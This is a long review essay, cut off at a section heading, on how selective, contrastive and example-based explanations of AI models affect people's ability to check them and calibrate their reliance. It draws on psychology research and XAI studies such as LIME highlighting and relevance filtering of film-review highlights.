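# Selective, incomplete and example-based explanations of AI models, and how they affect checking and calibration

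## How people explain, and what it takes to check a machine

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to give people reasons for what an AI model has done. Many models compute their outputs using millions of interacting numbers, and nobody can read the reasons for a decision directly off those numbers. Yet somebody usually has to act on the result. A doctor has to decide whether to accept a diagnosis, a loan officer a credit score, and an engineer the code that a chatbot wrote.

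When people explain things to each other, they give a few reasons, leave out most of the others, and point to examples. XAI researchers have borrowed these habits. An explanation is *selective* when its designer has used a rule, stated or not, to pick some of the reasons for an output and drop the rest. It is *incomplete* to the extent that it leaves out what produced the output. A short explanation is easier for the *recipient*, the person who reads it and has to act on it, but the recipient may miss the one fact that would have shown that the model was wrong, or right for a bad reason.

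Much of this borrowing goes back to the computer scientist Tim Miller. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, reviewed 23 papers that XAI researchers had compiled for a workshop. Of the 17 they judged to be on topic, one based its method on research into how people explain. They complained that experts were designing explanations for themselves. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, then surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to show what the field had been missing. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, credit that review with inspiring many later techniques.

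### Facts and foils

According to Miller's survey, people who ask why something happened nearly always have an alternative in mind. They are asking "why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened (the fact) and Q is what they expected instead (the *foil*). In Miller's example, Elizabeth opens a door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer for someone who wonders why she didn't leave the door closed, but a bad one for someone who wonders why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would also be a reason to do that. Speakers usually leave the foil unspoken, and listeners infer it from tone and context. Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber disagree that there is always a foil, because they think people ask some why-questions out of plain curiosity about how a fact fits into the world.

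The foil allows a much shorter answer. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods by features such as legs, eyes and wings. If a user asks why it classified a picture as a fly rather than a beetle, the program can mention only the eyes, since flies have five and beetles have two in Miller's simplified scheme. It can omit the legs because both have six. An explainer can give such an answer without knowing every cause of the classification, and Miller sees this as an opportunity for engineers. However, the answer leaves out whatever the fact and the foil have in common. If the program miscounted legs in the same way on flies and beetles, no correct answer to that question would reveal the error.

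### Which causes people cite

Many causes usually remain after the comparison with the foil. The psychologist Denis Hilton, whose work Miller draws on heavily, mapped the causes in a story that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had used in an experiment. Mr. Jones is driving home, goes through a yellow light, and dies when a truck driven by a teenager on drugs hits his car. The story is a few paragraphs long, but Hilton's map of it has over 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the death. People who explain the accident mention only a few of them.

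People look partly for abnormality when they choose a cause. Faulty seals were a better explanation for the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger than oxygen in the atmosphere, though the explosion needed both, because every shuttle launches into the same air and most do not have faulty seals. Miller notes that people preferred the seals even though they were only a likely cause and the oxygen was a known one, because people took the oxygen for granted. Kahneman and Tversky found the same preference for abnormal causes when they asked participants to complete a sentence about Mr. Jones beginning "if only". Participants who had read that he took an unusual route home tended to change the route, and those who had read that he left early tended to change the time.

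People also prefer explanations that involve intention. Hilton and colleagues described accidents on an icy road and varied whether the water had come from a storm, somebody's carelessness, or somebody spraying the road on purpose. Participants rated the deliberate act as the best explanation, followed by carelessness and then the storm. People will even choose an intentional act over a more immediate cause. For example, they accept poison in a meal as the explanation for a death, but if they learn that somebody put it there to kill, they cite that act instead.

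Philosophers have proposed further criteria, including necessity and robustness. Suppose either of two mutations gives a beetle long wings, but only at certain temperatures. Peter Lipton argued that the temperature is then the better explanation, even if we know which mutation the beetle has, because long wings require the right temperature but could have come from the other mutation. People also give more weight to robust causes, which would still have produced the effect if the surrounding conditions had been somewhat different.

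These rules are sensible for someone who wants to fix a fault or assign blame. They are less suited to examining a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories), where the worry is often a *spurious cue*, a feature that the model uses although it should have no bearing on the task. If a model relied on the same spurious cue in every picture, the cue would always be present, like the oxygen, and an explainer who looked for the unusual would leave it out.

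### Explaining to someone

People also tend to fit an explanation to what they think the listener already knows. Ben Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight. The report described both George and the circumstances of the fight. The researchers told each participant which of these a partner already knew about, then asked for an explanation of the assault. Participants tended to cite whatever they believed the partner didn't know, so they explained the same event differently while staying true to the report.

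Hilton connects this to the rules that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for cooperative conversation, which are to say what you believe, say as much as the listener needs and no more, be relevant, and be clear. Listeners expect speakers to follow these rules. In an experiment by Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger, participants predicted the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When the researchers added irrelevant details about the student, the predictions became less extreme in both directions. In a follow-up, Tetlock and colleagues told some participants that the details had been drawn at random, and the effect disappeared. People had evidently assumed that the details mattered because somebody had mentioned them. A listener who reasons this way may also assume that what goes unmentioned does not matter, and that assumption is riskier when a machine has produced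 the explanation.

The psychologist Bertram Malle divides explaining into two jobs, gathering reasons and communicating them. Gathering reasons takes some idea of what would count as an adequate explanation and some access to the causes. Communicating them brings in other goals, such as passing on knowledge, winning trust or making somebody look irrational. Wording alone can serve these goals. "She went back because the key is in the house" and "she went back because she thinks the key is in the house" give the same reason, but a speaker who chooses the second hints that she may be mistaken. Lai and colleagues, who built a framework for selecting reasons to suit the recipient, say that developers of XAI methods have worked on gathering reasons but paid little attention to communicating them. A method can fail at either job, by getting the model's reasons wrong or by getting them right but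 leaving out the one the recipient needed.

### Why no explanation is complete

The main thesis of *Causal Explanation*, by the philosopher David Lewis, is that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history". Causal histories are enormous, so an explanation always leaves something out. The causes of a car crash might include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of those has its own causes, and there are further steps between any two in the chain. Even the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother is part of the history. One person may blame the tyre, another the drink and a third the driver's upbringing without contradicting each other, because they differ only over which part of the history matters for their purposes. Lewis calls the complete truth about the causal history the "whole explanation", but he thinks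 it very unlikely that anyone could ever know it or pass it on.

He also counts negative information as explanatory. If someone asks why the CIA man was there when His Excellency dropped dead, "just coincidence" is a real answer because it rules out a plot. People who check models often want this kind of answer, for instance that an applicant's race played no part in a decision, but a list of the three strongest reasons does not provide it.

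On Lewis's view, an incomplete explanation is not defective in itself. It becomes a problem when the recipient doesn't notice that it is incomplete, and psychologists have good evidence that this happens. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the experiment by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil that gave the *illusion of explanatory depth* its name. Participants first learned to use a 7-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge. They rated their understanding of how 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, work. Then they wrote out, step by step, how four of these work, answered a question that required real knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they tried to explain than before. Participants overestimated their understanding more for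 mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, reports that people who try to explain a cylinder lock, a flush toilet or a bicycle may come up with only one or two correct components, and that they often do not notice what is missing until they try. Training does not remove the problem, since Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field of study, though not everyday devices. Easy access to answers may make it worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* lists as a likely factor people's belief that they already know whatever a search engine or an AI could readily supply. In XAI, a recipient who reads a short explanation and reports that the model now makes sense has therefore given only weak evidence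 of understanding it.

Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, takes a calmer view of the same problem in science. Nearly everything has many causes, so every explanation is incomplete, but researchers who treat their explanations as provisional and try to refute them can find the limits of their understanding. The same attitude would help a person checking a model, but it requires effort and an explanation with enough content to refute.

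### Why selected reasons and examples help people learn

Selectivity also has benefits. Miller reports that the psychologist Tania Lombrozo sees explanation as a kind of filter on what people believe about causes. *Explanation Is Effective Because It Is Selective* reviews research on which observations make people ask "why?" and which answers satisfy them. People are more curious when they expect the answer to teach them something useful, and more satisfied when it seems to do so. They can misjudge whether an answer does this, but the review finds evidence that seeking and judging explanations selectively can help people learn.

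Examples help because a learner can compare several members of a category and work out what they share, without anyone having to state the rule. Trying to explain the examples leads learners to rely more on shared patterns, sometimes too much. In an experiment that Miller describes, Joseph Williams and colleagues had people learn categories from examples. Some explained why each example belonged in its category, while others thought aloud. The explainers did better on items that fitted the general pattern and worse on the exceptions. Someone who learns about a model from typical examples could likewise overlook the unusual cases where it fails.

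### What checking a machine requires

Before anyone can check a model's reasons, some method has to extract them. The most popular methods produce a *feature attribution*, a list of scores for how much each part of the input pushed the model towards its output. The parts might be words in a film review or patches of a photograph.

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, is one of the best-known ways to get such scores. It works on one output at a time and needs no access to the inside of the model. Take a review that a model has labelled positive. LIME makes many altered copies of it by deleting words at random, runs the model on each copy, and records how the probability of "positive" changes. It then fits a simple formula to these results:

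g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

Each z is 1 if a word is present in the copy and 0 if it is missing. LIME chooses the weights w to minimize the sum of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² over all the copies, where f(z) is the model's actual output and π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original. If deleting "superb" typically lowers the probability by 0.4, "superb" gets a weight of about +0.4. The recipient normally sees only the words with the largest weights, so a LIME explanation is already selective.

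Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, argue that simplified stand-ins like this one have more in common with scientific models than with everyday explanations. Newtonian physics works well for most engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. Physicists know roughly where that happens, but a layperson given a local approximation usually doesn't know where it stops being valid. They also show that a single weight per feature cannot express an effect that depends on how much the feature changes or on other features. Suppose you believe a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If you then hear that it has three wings, you will probably conclude that it lost one, but if you hear that it has two, you may decide it is a fly. The effect of a missing wing often depends on the legs as well.

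An attribution can therefore be neat and still describe the model poorly. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Miller similarly distinguishes explaining how a decision came about from justifying it, which means giving reasons why it is a good decision.

People often give plausible explanations that are not faithful. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) cites classic psychological work suggesting that people's reports of their own reasoning can be highly inaccurate. It also gives the example of admissions decisions, where people can cite legitimate information to justify a preference based on race. Tan criticizes the practice of collecting human explanations and treating them as the correct answers when grading a machine's.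 A machine's explanation could closely match a human one and still misdescribe how the machine works.

Recipients are not much help in catching this, because the explanations they like best may not be the most likely to be true. Lombrozo asked participants about a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several. When participants weren't told how common the diseases were, they chose the single disease. Figures showing that the combination was more probable weakened that preference but did not remove it.

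What matters in the end is what the recipient does with the output. There are four possibilities:

| | The model's output is right | The model's output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Recipient agrees** | Correct acceptance | Overreliance |
| **Recipient disagrees** | Underreliance | Correct rejection |

*Calibrated reliance* means accepting a model's outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. How often people agree with the model does not measure this. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Ann accepts 76 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones. Ben accepts 64 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. Both agree with the model 80 times, but Ann makes 92 correct decisions and Ben makes 68, fewer than the 80 he would have made by accepting every answer. Ben accepts 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, so any explanation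 he saw did not help him tell them apart.

Checking a model can mean judging single outputs, but it can also mean predicting what the model would do with an untried input. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that an explanation of one decision covers only the part of the model relevant to that decision and gives no evidence that the whole model is trustworthy. A recipient who predicts the model's outputs correctly may still not know the reasons for them. Tan borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Wilson and the psychologist Frank Keil: most drivers know that turning the key will start the engine, but hardly any of them could give a detailed account of why.

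An *audit*, an examination meant to find out whether a model departs from its intended behaviour, requires more. Intended behaviour includes both what the people responsible for a model want it to do and the reasons for which they want it done. Suppose Miller's arthropod program had learned from photographs in which every spider sat on a web, and had come to detect webs. It would label those photographs correctly, so a user would be right to accept the labels, and after seeing enough of them could predict the next one. But the program would be using the wrong reason, and it might fail on a spider that was not on a web. To find this out in advance, an auditor would need an explanation that mentioned the web, but a designer who wanted the explanation to sound sensible to an entomologist would have a motive to show the eight legs instead.

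Miller writes that when the goal is to win a person's trust, an explanation that is less likely to be true but more convincing could in some cases serve better than the true cause, and the explainer's goal then differs from that of the recipient, who wants to understand the decision. Lai and colleagues describe a field that has been moving from raising trust towards calibrating it, so that people can tell a model's correct predictions from its incorrect ones. Calibration requires explanations that help the recipient find the explainer's flaws, and they point out that people rarely explain themselves with that aim.

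## Selecting which reasons to show

A feature attribution for a film review can contain hundreds of scores, one for each word, so someone has to choose which ones to show the recipient. Designers usually use a fixed rule for this. The rule deserves as much attention as the method that produced the scores, because different rules applied to the same scores can give quite different impressions of the model.

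### One review, five rules

Suppose a classifier labels this review positive: "The Netflix plot: dull, not excellent." An attribution method gives "excellent" +0.30, "Netflix" +0.25, "dull" −0.20, "the" +0.10, "plot" +0.05 and "not" −0.05, where positive scores push towards the label "positive". The model labels a review positive if its scores total more than zero, and these total +0.45. The label is wrong, because the reviewer disliked the film. The model treated "excellent" as praise despite the "not" before it, and "Netflix", which is only the name of a streaming service, also raised the total.

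The simplest rule is to show the words with the largest effect on the model. A program ignores the signs, sorts the scores by size and keeps the first few. If it keeps three, the recipient sees "excellent", "Netflix" and "dull", which reveal both of the model's mistakes. The rule doesn't consider what sounds sensible, which is an advantage here. However, it can leave out many small scores that add up to more than the few large ones. If a longer review contained another hundred words at +0.01 each, they would outweigh all six of these words together, but a top-three list would include none of them.

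Another rule is to show only the reasons that separate the output from a foil. With just two labels, asking "why positive rather than negative?" doesn't remove any reasons, because every push towards one label is an equal push away from the other. A foil can narrow the reasons more when it is a different case. Suppose the model labelled "The Netflix plot: dull, not terrible" negative, with "terrible" at −0.40 and the other words scoring as before, for a total of −0.25. Someone who asks why the model treated the two reviews differently needs only "excellent" and "terrible", because the other five words, including "Netflix", contribute the same amount to both scores.

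The remaining rules depend on who is reading. Lai and colleagues turned three of the human habits that Miller surveyed into goals for a program:

- *Relevance* favours reasons that the recipient would consider important for the task. Someone judging film reviews would pick "excellent", "dull" and "not".
- *Abnormality* favours reasons that the recipient would find surprising. An engineer looking for faults would want to see "Netflix" and "the".
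- *Changeability* favours reasons that the recipient can do something about. A refused loan applicant can apply for credit less often more easily than she can raise her income. If our reviewer wanted the model to label her review correctly, she could find another word for "excellent" and cut "the", but the film would still be on Netflix.

| Rule | Words displayed | Their sum | Sum of the words left out |
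|---|---|---|---|
| Largest effect (top three) | excellent, Netflix, dull | +0.35 | +0.10 |
| Difference from the "terrible" review | excellent | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| Relevance | excellent, dull, not | +0.05 | +0.40 |
| Abnormality | Netflix, the | +0.35 | +0.10 |
| Changeability | excellent, the | +0.40 | +0.05 |

The relevance rule gives the worst account of the model. The words it displays sum to +0.05, a ninth of the total, and a recipient who saw only those would think the model had scored the review as almost evenly balanced. That impression might still help her by prompting her to reread the review and reject the label, although she would learn nothing about Netflix.

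Selecting reasons by changeability has a different problem: changing everything shown may not be enough to change the label. If the reviewer replaced "excellent" with a word that scores zero and cut "the", the total would fall to +0.05 and the label would still be positive.

Lai and colleagues' abnormality criterion is based on how people select explanations, but people tend to leave out causes that are always present. The criterion instead compares the model's reasons with what the recipient expects. An engineer would be surprised to see "Netflix" however often it came up, so the criterion is better suited to finding spurious cues, provided that somebody can predict what will surprise the recipient.

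### Contrastive answers from an agent

A foil can considerably shorten the explanation of a plan. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, worked out how to do this for programs that choose their actions using beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). The designer writes such a program as a tree, with a goal at the top, alternative ways of reaching it underneath, and single actions at the bottom.

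In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee. It can get poor free coffee from the kitchen if it has a staff card, either its own or a colleague's. It can get decent free coffee from Ann's office if Ann is in, or good coffee from a shop if it has money. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. If a user asks why it fetched its own card, the full explanation has six parts: it wanted kitchen coffee, its own card was available, a staff card was available, Ann was out, it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the user asks why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, only two parts remain: its own card was available, and it preferred to use that one.

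To cut six parts to two, the program finds the point where the paths to the two actions split and drops the goals and conditions above it, since they apply to both actions. It keeps the reasons for choosing one branch over the other. It also drops the conditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that a user who asks about this action saw nothing odd in the ones before it. If the user names no foil, the program considers every action that could have replaced this one and drops a reason only if it is irrelevant to all of them.

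Winikoff ran the method on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once the full explanation had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stopped getting longer. But the contrastive explanation hides any mistake above the split, such as a wrong belief that Ann was out.

Winikoff then tested the explanations on people, and analysed 104 of the 161 responses after removing careless and inconsistent ones. Participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones and a third saw none. Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, with median ratings on a five-point scale of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But participants did not rate the contrastive explanations higher for quality or find their level of detail more suitable.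 When Winikoff showed everyone both kinds side by side, participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two.

A badly chosen foil can leave out the reason people want, as one of the scenarios where they preferred the full explanation shows. The robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compared this with flipping it by tossing. The explanation left out that the pancake was ready to flip, because that applies to both methods. Winikoff suspects that participants had never considered tossing and wanted to know why the robot had flipped the pancake at that moment.

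The group that saw no explanations trusted the systems about as much as the others did. In two scenarios, they were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read the full explanation. Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may lower confidence. The systems were all behaving properly, so the higher trust was deserved, but the experiment does not show whether contrastive explanations would have helped anyone notice a robot making a mistake.

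### Which kinds of explanation people like

Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of styles in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*. They assigned each of 698 people to one of six scenarios, such as a refused loan, a warning of heart disease or a film recommendation, and asked them to rank six explanations of the AI's decision. One explanation listed all the causes. Another described what would have changed the outcome. Two contrasted the case with one that had the opposite outcome, either another person's or the participant's own from an earlier time. The last two described a similar person with the same outcome, one briefly and one in full.

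Overall, participants ranked the complete explanation highest for trust, usefulness, understanding and sufficiency of detail, even though they found it harder to pick out the important information in it. This is some evidence against the view that people naturally prefer short, contrastive explanations. The exception was the refused loan, where participants preferred the statement of what would have changed the outcome and the contrast with an approved customer. This is presumably because someone who is refused a loan wants to know how to get one, whereas someone who is recommended a film has no problem to fix.

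In written comments, 135 participants justified their rankings by naming a feature that an explanation mentioned or should not have mentioned. They often liked explanations that cited features they already believed were decisive. One wrote that "not being employed is the most critical problem". Such comments were rarer in the medical scenarios, where people had fewer prior beliefs. The researchers had told participants that the AI was reliable and accurate, and they measured opinions, not decisions, so we cannot tell from the rankings which style would help people detect a faulty model.

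The loan scenario gives some reason to doubt that the explanations participants preferred would help people check a model. The complete explanation told the applicant that she was unemployed with no income, and also that she was a single woman paying rent. Participants preferred the statement of what would have changed the outcome, which mentioned only her employment and income. An applicant who wanted to know whether the bank's model was using her sex would have learned this only from the complete explanation. Five participants in this scenario objected to demographic features as useless or irrelevant to the decision. A filter that learned from their comments would remove sex from the explanation, but the model could still use it.

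### Learning what a recipient finds relevant

Lai and colleagues built such a filter and tested it on film reviews. They trained a classifier on only 200 IMDb reviews so that it would make enough mistakes for people to catch. It was right on 85.2% of test reviews. They used LIME to score the words in each review and highlighted the ten highest-scoring words, in blue for positive and red for negative, with darker shades for stronger effects.

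In the input phase that followed, participants read ten sample reviews. The researchers used an algorithm to pick reviews whose important words appear in many others, so that a few answers would apply to many reviews. Some participants gave *open-ended* input by writing down the words they would use to judge each review. Others gave *critique-based* input by looking at the words LIME had highlighted and saying whether they agreed that each one should matter.

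Each person provided only about a hundred labelled words, so the researchers needed a way to extend these answers to words that the person had never seen. They used a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability:

P(relevant) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w·v))

Here v is a list of 100 numbers that represents a word. It comes from GloVe, a published collection in which words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. Training adjusts b and the weights w so that the words a participant chose get high probabilities. If she marked "excellent" as relevant, "superb" will probably get a high probability too.

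The formula also needs examples of irrelevant words. The words that participants had rejected in their critiques were unreliable examples, because people tended to reject any word that pointed against the review's overall verdict, even when the highlighting showed its direction correctly. The researchers instead drew an equal number of words at random from those that the participant had not selected.

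In the main task, participants saw the model's prediction and highlights while judging 20 new reviews. If the formula predicted that a participant would find a highlighted word irrelevant, the word turned grey. Participants could still see that the word had affected the prediction, but its colour no longer showed in which direction or how strongly.

The formula processes each word without the sentence around it, so it always treats "not" the same way. In practice, "not" and "no" were among the words it greyed out most often, after both kinds of input. In our six-word review, greying out "not" would leave "excellent" and "dull" and remove the word that shows the reviewer was not praising the film. A person reading the review would consider "not" highly relevant, but the formula estimates a word's relevance from how people use it in general.

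### What the two studies found

The first study had 118 participants, who saw either the original LIME highlights or highlights filtered by their own input. Everyone judged the same 20 reviews, and the model was wrong about half of them. Filtering made no significant difference to accuracy or overreliance. If anything, people who had given open-ended input did slightly worse than the rest. They had named only 11 different words on average, compared with 52 for those who critiqued the model's highlights, and their ten most popular words were all positive. The resulting filters greyed out useful words such as "best" and left in words such as "this". Participants in both filtered groups had extra work to do and found the task more mentally demanding, but they also rated the AI as more useful and felt they understood it better.

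Two of the 20 reviews accounted for most of the errors in this study, and the researchers suspected that their choice of reviews had distorted the result. They ran a second study with 161 people and dropped the input phase. They used one filter for everyone, trained on the majority opinion of the people who gave critiques in the first study. Some participants saw the original 20 reviews, and others saw randomly drawn reviews, again with the model wrong about half the time.

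On the random reviews, the filter raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8% and reduced overreliance from 44.4% to 31.5%. On the old set, it again produced no gain, and the trend was slightly negative.

On random reviews, the filtered highlights improved calibration rather than just reducing trust, because participants rejected more wrong predictions without rejecting more correct ones. Since half of the predictions were wrong, the published figures imply that participants accepted about 94% of the correct predictions with the original highlights and 95% with the filtered ones. The gain would probably be smaller in normal use. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 85.2% of the time, their accuracy would rise from about 88% to 91%.

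Both studies compared filtered highlights with unfiltered ones. Neither had a group that saw predictions without highlights, so the filter may only have undone some of the harm caused by the unfiltered highlights.

### Where the improvement came from

Given how the filter works, it may have passed on what other people know about film reviews rather than helped people to see how the model worked.

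The filter is based on participants' opinions about which words should matter and on GloVe word vectors, which reflect how people use words. The classifier affects which words people critique and which are highlighted in the first place, but not which highlights the filter keeps. A second model could give "excellent", "dull" and "not" the same scores as the first model does, and give every other word, including "Netflix", a score of zero. If a relevance filter hid the irrelevant words, the two models would have identical explanations for our review, and nobody could tell from them which model had the spurious cue.

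The results fit this reading. When the model was wrong about a random review, 35.9% of the original highlights supported the correct answer, compared with 43.5% after filtering. When the model was right, the share barely changed, from 77.7% to 79.2%. A model that reaches the wrong answer has often relied on words that shouldn't matter, so removing them leaves a larger share of highlights that support the correct answer. A participant could benefit from this by following the colours, without thinking about the model. Lai and colleagues credit participants' reasonable intuitions about judging film reviews, and say it is unclear whether the benefit would survive if the people providing input knew little about the task. They suggest asking experts for input.

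However, they also point out that the grey words might have worked as a warning. A recipient who sees that half of the model's top ten words are grey learns that the model relied on things people consider irrelevant, and removing the words altogether would hide this. The studies cannot separate the two explanations. One way to do so would be to highlight the words that the formula rates as relevant, regardless of their LIME scores. If people did just as well with those highlights, which would not depend on the model, the improvement must have come from human knowledge of the task.

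Where the help comes from doesn't matter to someone who only wants to label film reviews correctly, but it does matter to someone who wants to know what the model will do next. For that person, one result of the second study is worrying. Participants with the filter had seen less about the model, yet they reported a better understanding of how it made its predictions, even on the old set of reviews, where their decisions were no better. People in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments similarly overestimated how well they understood a zipper before they tried to explain it.

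### Choosing a kind of explanation

A designer can choose between kinds of explanation, as well as between reasons within one kind. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022), in *Learning to Explain Selectively*, trained a program to choose between kinds separately for each person and each question.

The experiment used Quizbowl, a trivia game in which a question appears word by word, starting with the most obscure clue, and players compete to answer first. Players lose points for wrong answers, so they have to judge how confident to be. Each player had an AI assistant whose current best guess was always on the screen. The program could add the assistant's other guesses with its confidence in each, similar questions from its training data, highlights on important words, and a signal for whether the best guess was good enough to answer with now. Players could see these in 20 combinations.

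The program predicted how well the player would do with each combination, using the question, the assistant's confidence, the player's record so far and the amount of highlighting. Feng and Boyd-Graber gave more credit for early answers, scoring a correct answer at 0.3 points halfway through a question and 0.05 at the end. The program also had to balance using combinations that had worked before against trying others that might work better. Statisticians call this a *bandit problem*, after a gambler choosing between slot machines. The algorithm they used adds a bonus to each prediction that grows with its uncertainty, then picks the combination with the highest total, so it keeps testing options with little data.

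They tested this on 20 expert players, who competed in a live tournament, and 20 crowdworkers, who played alone. For the experts, the learned choice worked better than every alternative, including showing everything and showing the fixed combination that did best in the researchers' earlier work. The crowdworkers were far worse at the game than the AI. Explanations of any kind helped them considerably, but only the crowdworkers given the learned choice played about as well as the AI alone.

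The result for the experts is more interesting. A crowdworker could match the AI by answering with its guess whenever the signal indicated it, and the program would learn to encourage this because it was rewarded for points, not for anyone's understanding. Experts have knowledge to add, so their improvement suggests that the right explanation at the right time helped them combine what they knew with what the AI had found. Each experiment had only 20 people, however, so the findings are promising but preliminary.

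Quizbowl gives a program constant feedback about which explanations work. Most software gets no such feedback, so the user or the developer has to choose which explanation to show. Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that neither is well placed to do this. Explanation techniques provide different information. Some show which parts of an X-ray drove a diagnosis, others how the X-ray would have to differ to change it, and others which training images resemble it most. A user who is puzzled by the diagnosis thinks about it in ordinary language, but has to pick a technique by name before she has seen what any of them can do. A developer may know the techniques but not what puzzles the user.

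Vlases and Morrison put this formally. A user's state of uncertainty is ω = (x, y, φ), where x is the input, y is the model's output and φ is the gap in her understanding, including why she wants to fill it. Of all the available techniques E, only a subset E\*(ω) would help her. The *selection problem* occurs when the technique she picks, ê, is outside that subset:

ê ∉ E\*(ω)

The argument holds only if users cannot reliably match their questions to techniques. Vlases and Morrison support this indirectly. They note that researchers had to compile a bank of typical user questions to connect questions with techniques, and that people who applied the bank found some questions hard to tell apart. Vlases and Morrison did not test any users, and they list doing so as future work.

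Vlases and Morrison propose letting a language model do the matching. It would classify the user's question and pass it to a suitable technique. Their design for medical imaging has four techniques. Users would not have to learn what the techniques do, but this cannot fully solve the problem as Vlases and Morrison define it, because the right technique depends on φ, which may not be in the question. Two people can type "why did it say pneumonia?" when one wants to contest the diagnosis and the other wants to learn how radiologists recognize the disease. A system that uses only the words of the question will give both the same explanation. Vlases and Morrison are aware of this, and suggest that the system could ask about the user's goal before choosing a technique.

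### What people infer from the chosen reason

A chosen reason also gives the listener information that the speaker never states. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, in *Inference From Explanation* (2021), begin with a flatmate called Suzy, who needs to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. You know she is good at one subject and bad at the other, but you have forgotten which. She shouts, "I got into med school because I passed anatomy!" You would probably conclude that anatomy was her weak subject, because people tend to cite the unlikely cause.

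People don't always prefer to cite unlikely causes. If passing either exam had been enough, they would be more inclined to cite the one Suzy was likely to pass. Kirfel and colleagues confirmed this with animations in which two balls had to get past barriers, one of which stopped the ball 80% of the time and the other 20%. In another version, two employees set off a motion detector, one of them against the boss's instructions. When the outcome needed both causes, 89% of participants chose the abnormal one as the explanation, compared with 32% when either cause was enough.

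The researchers then turned the task around. Participants heard which cause somebody else had cited and had to work out what that person had seen. In the second of two experiments, 143 participants knew which cause was abnormal but not whether the outcome had needed both causes. In this experiment, 87% of them had themselves cited the abnormal cause when both were necessary, and 33% when either was enough. If the two situations are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that both causes were necessary, given that the speaker cited the abnormal one:

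(0.87 × 0.5) / (0.87 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.5) = 0.725

Participants' average answer was 74 on a scale from 0 to 100. When the speaker had cited the normal cause, the same calculation gives about 16, and participants averaged 27. Their average answers were on the correct side of the midpoint in both cases, but they inferred less from the speaker's choice to cite a normal cause than that choice supported.

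Singling out one cause can teach people more than showing them the events alone. In *Functional rule inference from causal selection explanations* (2024), participants guessed the hidden rule that decided the outcome of random draws from urns. Those who were also told which draw a person would pick out as the cause came closer to the rule than those who saw only the draws or who got other information about which draws were relevant. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) builds a formal theory on this idea, in which many of the qualities people value in explanations follow from the aim of communicating well.

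This works because the speaker and listener choose causes in the same way. Kirfel and colleagues note that if a listener knew that a speaker always cites the abnormal cause, the listener could no longer tell from the choice whether both causes were necessary. In the calculation above, 0.87 and 0.33 would both become 1, and the answer would be 0.5, the probability the listener started with.

People usually don't know how a machine selects which reasons to show, and assume it selects them as a person would. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to anyone who has either a low income or a rare type of default on record, and an applicant has both. The software always reports the rarer factor, so it gives the default as the reason. If she interprets this as she would a person's explanation, she will tend to think that the refusal required both factors, and that she will get the loan once she clears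 the default. She clears it, applies again, and the model refuses her because of her income. Everything the software reported was true, but she was misled because she treated its choice of reason as informative, as it would have been from a person.

Omissions can mislead in a similar way. *Unifying inference and selection in causal attribution* (2026) reports an experiment in which 215 people had to explain events they had only partly seen. They first inferred the hidden causes, then chose which causes to mention. So when an explanation leaves out a cause, the speaker may think that it didn't happen or that it isn't worth mentioning. With a relevance filter, a cause may also be missing because a formula predicted that the recipient would not care about it. Someone who sees only "excellent" and "dull" cannot tell that "Netflix" also had a score.

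The machine does not have to imitate human choices to avoid this. Kirfel and colleagues observe that if everyone's preferences were reversed, explanations would be just as informative, because listeners would know what to expect. It might be enough to tell recipients the rule for selecting reasons. Tetlock's participants stopped reading meaning into irrelevant details once they heard that the details had been drawn at random. A rule such as "these are the three words with the largest effect" is easy to state and understand. It is harder to describe as clearly a formula with a hundred weights fitted to other people's opinions, or a program that changes the explanation from one question to the next according to what has worked before.

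## Leaving reasons out and stating how much is missing

Someone who knows how a program selected its reasons may still not know how many it left out. Designers could also state how much is missing, ideally as a number, but they would first have to decide what counts as missing.

### The truth and the whole truth

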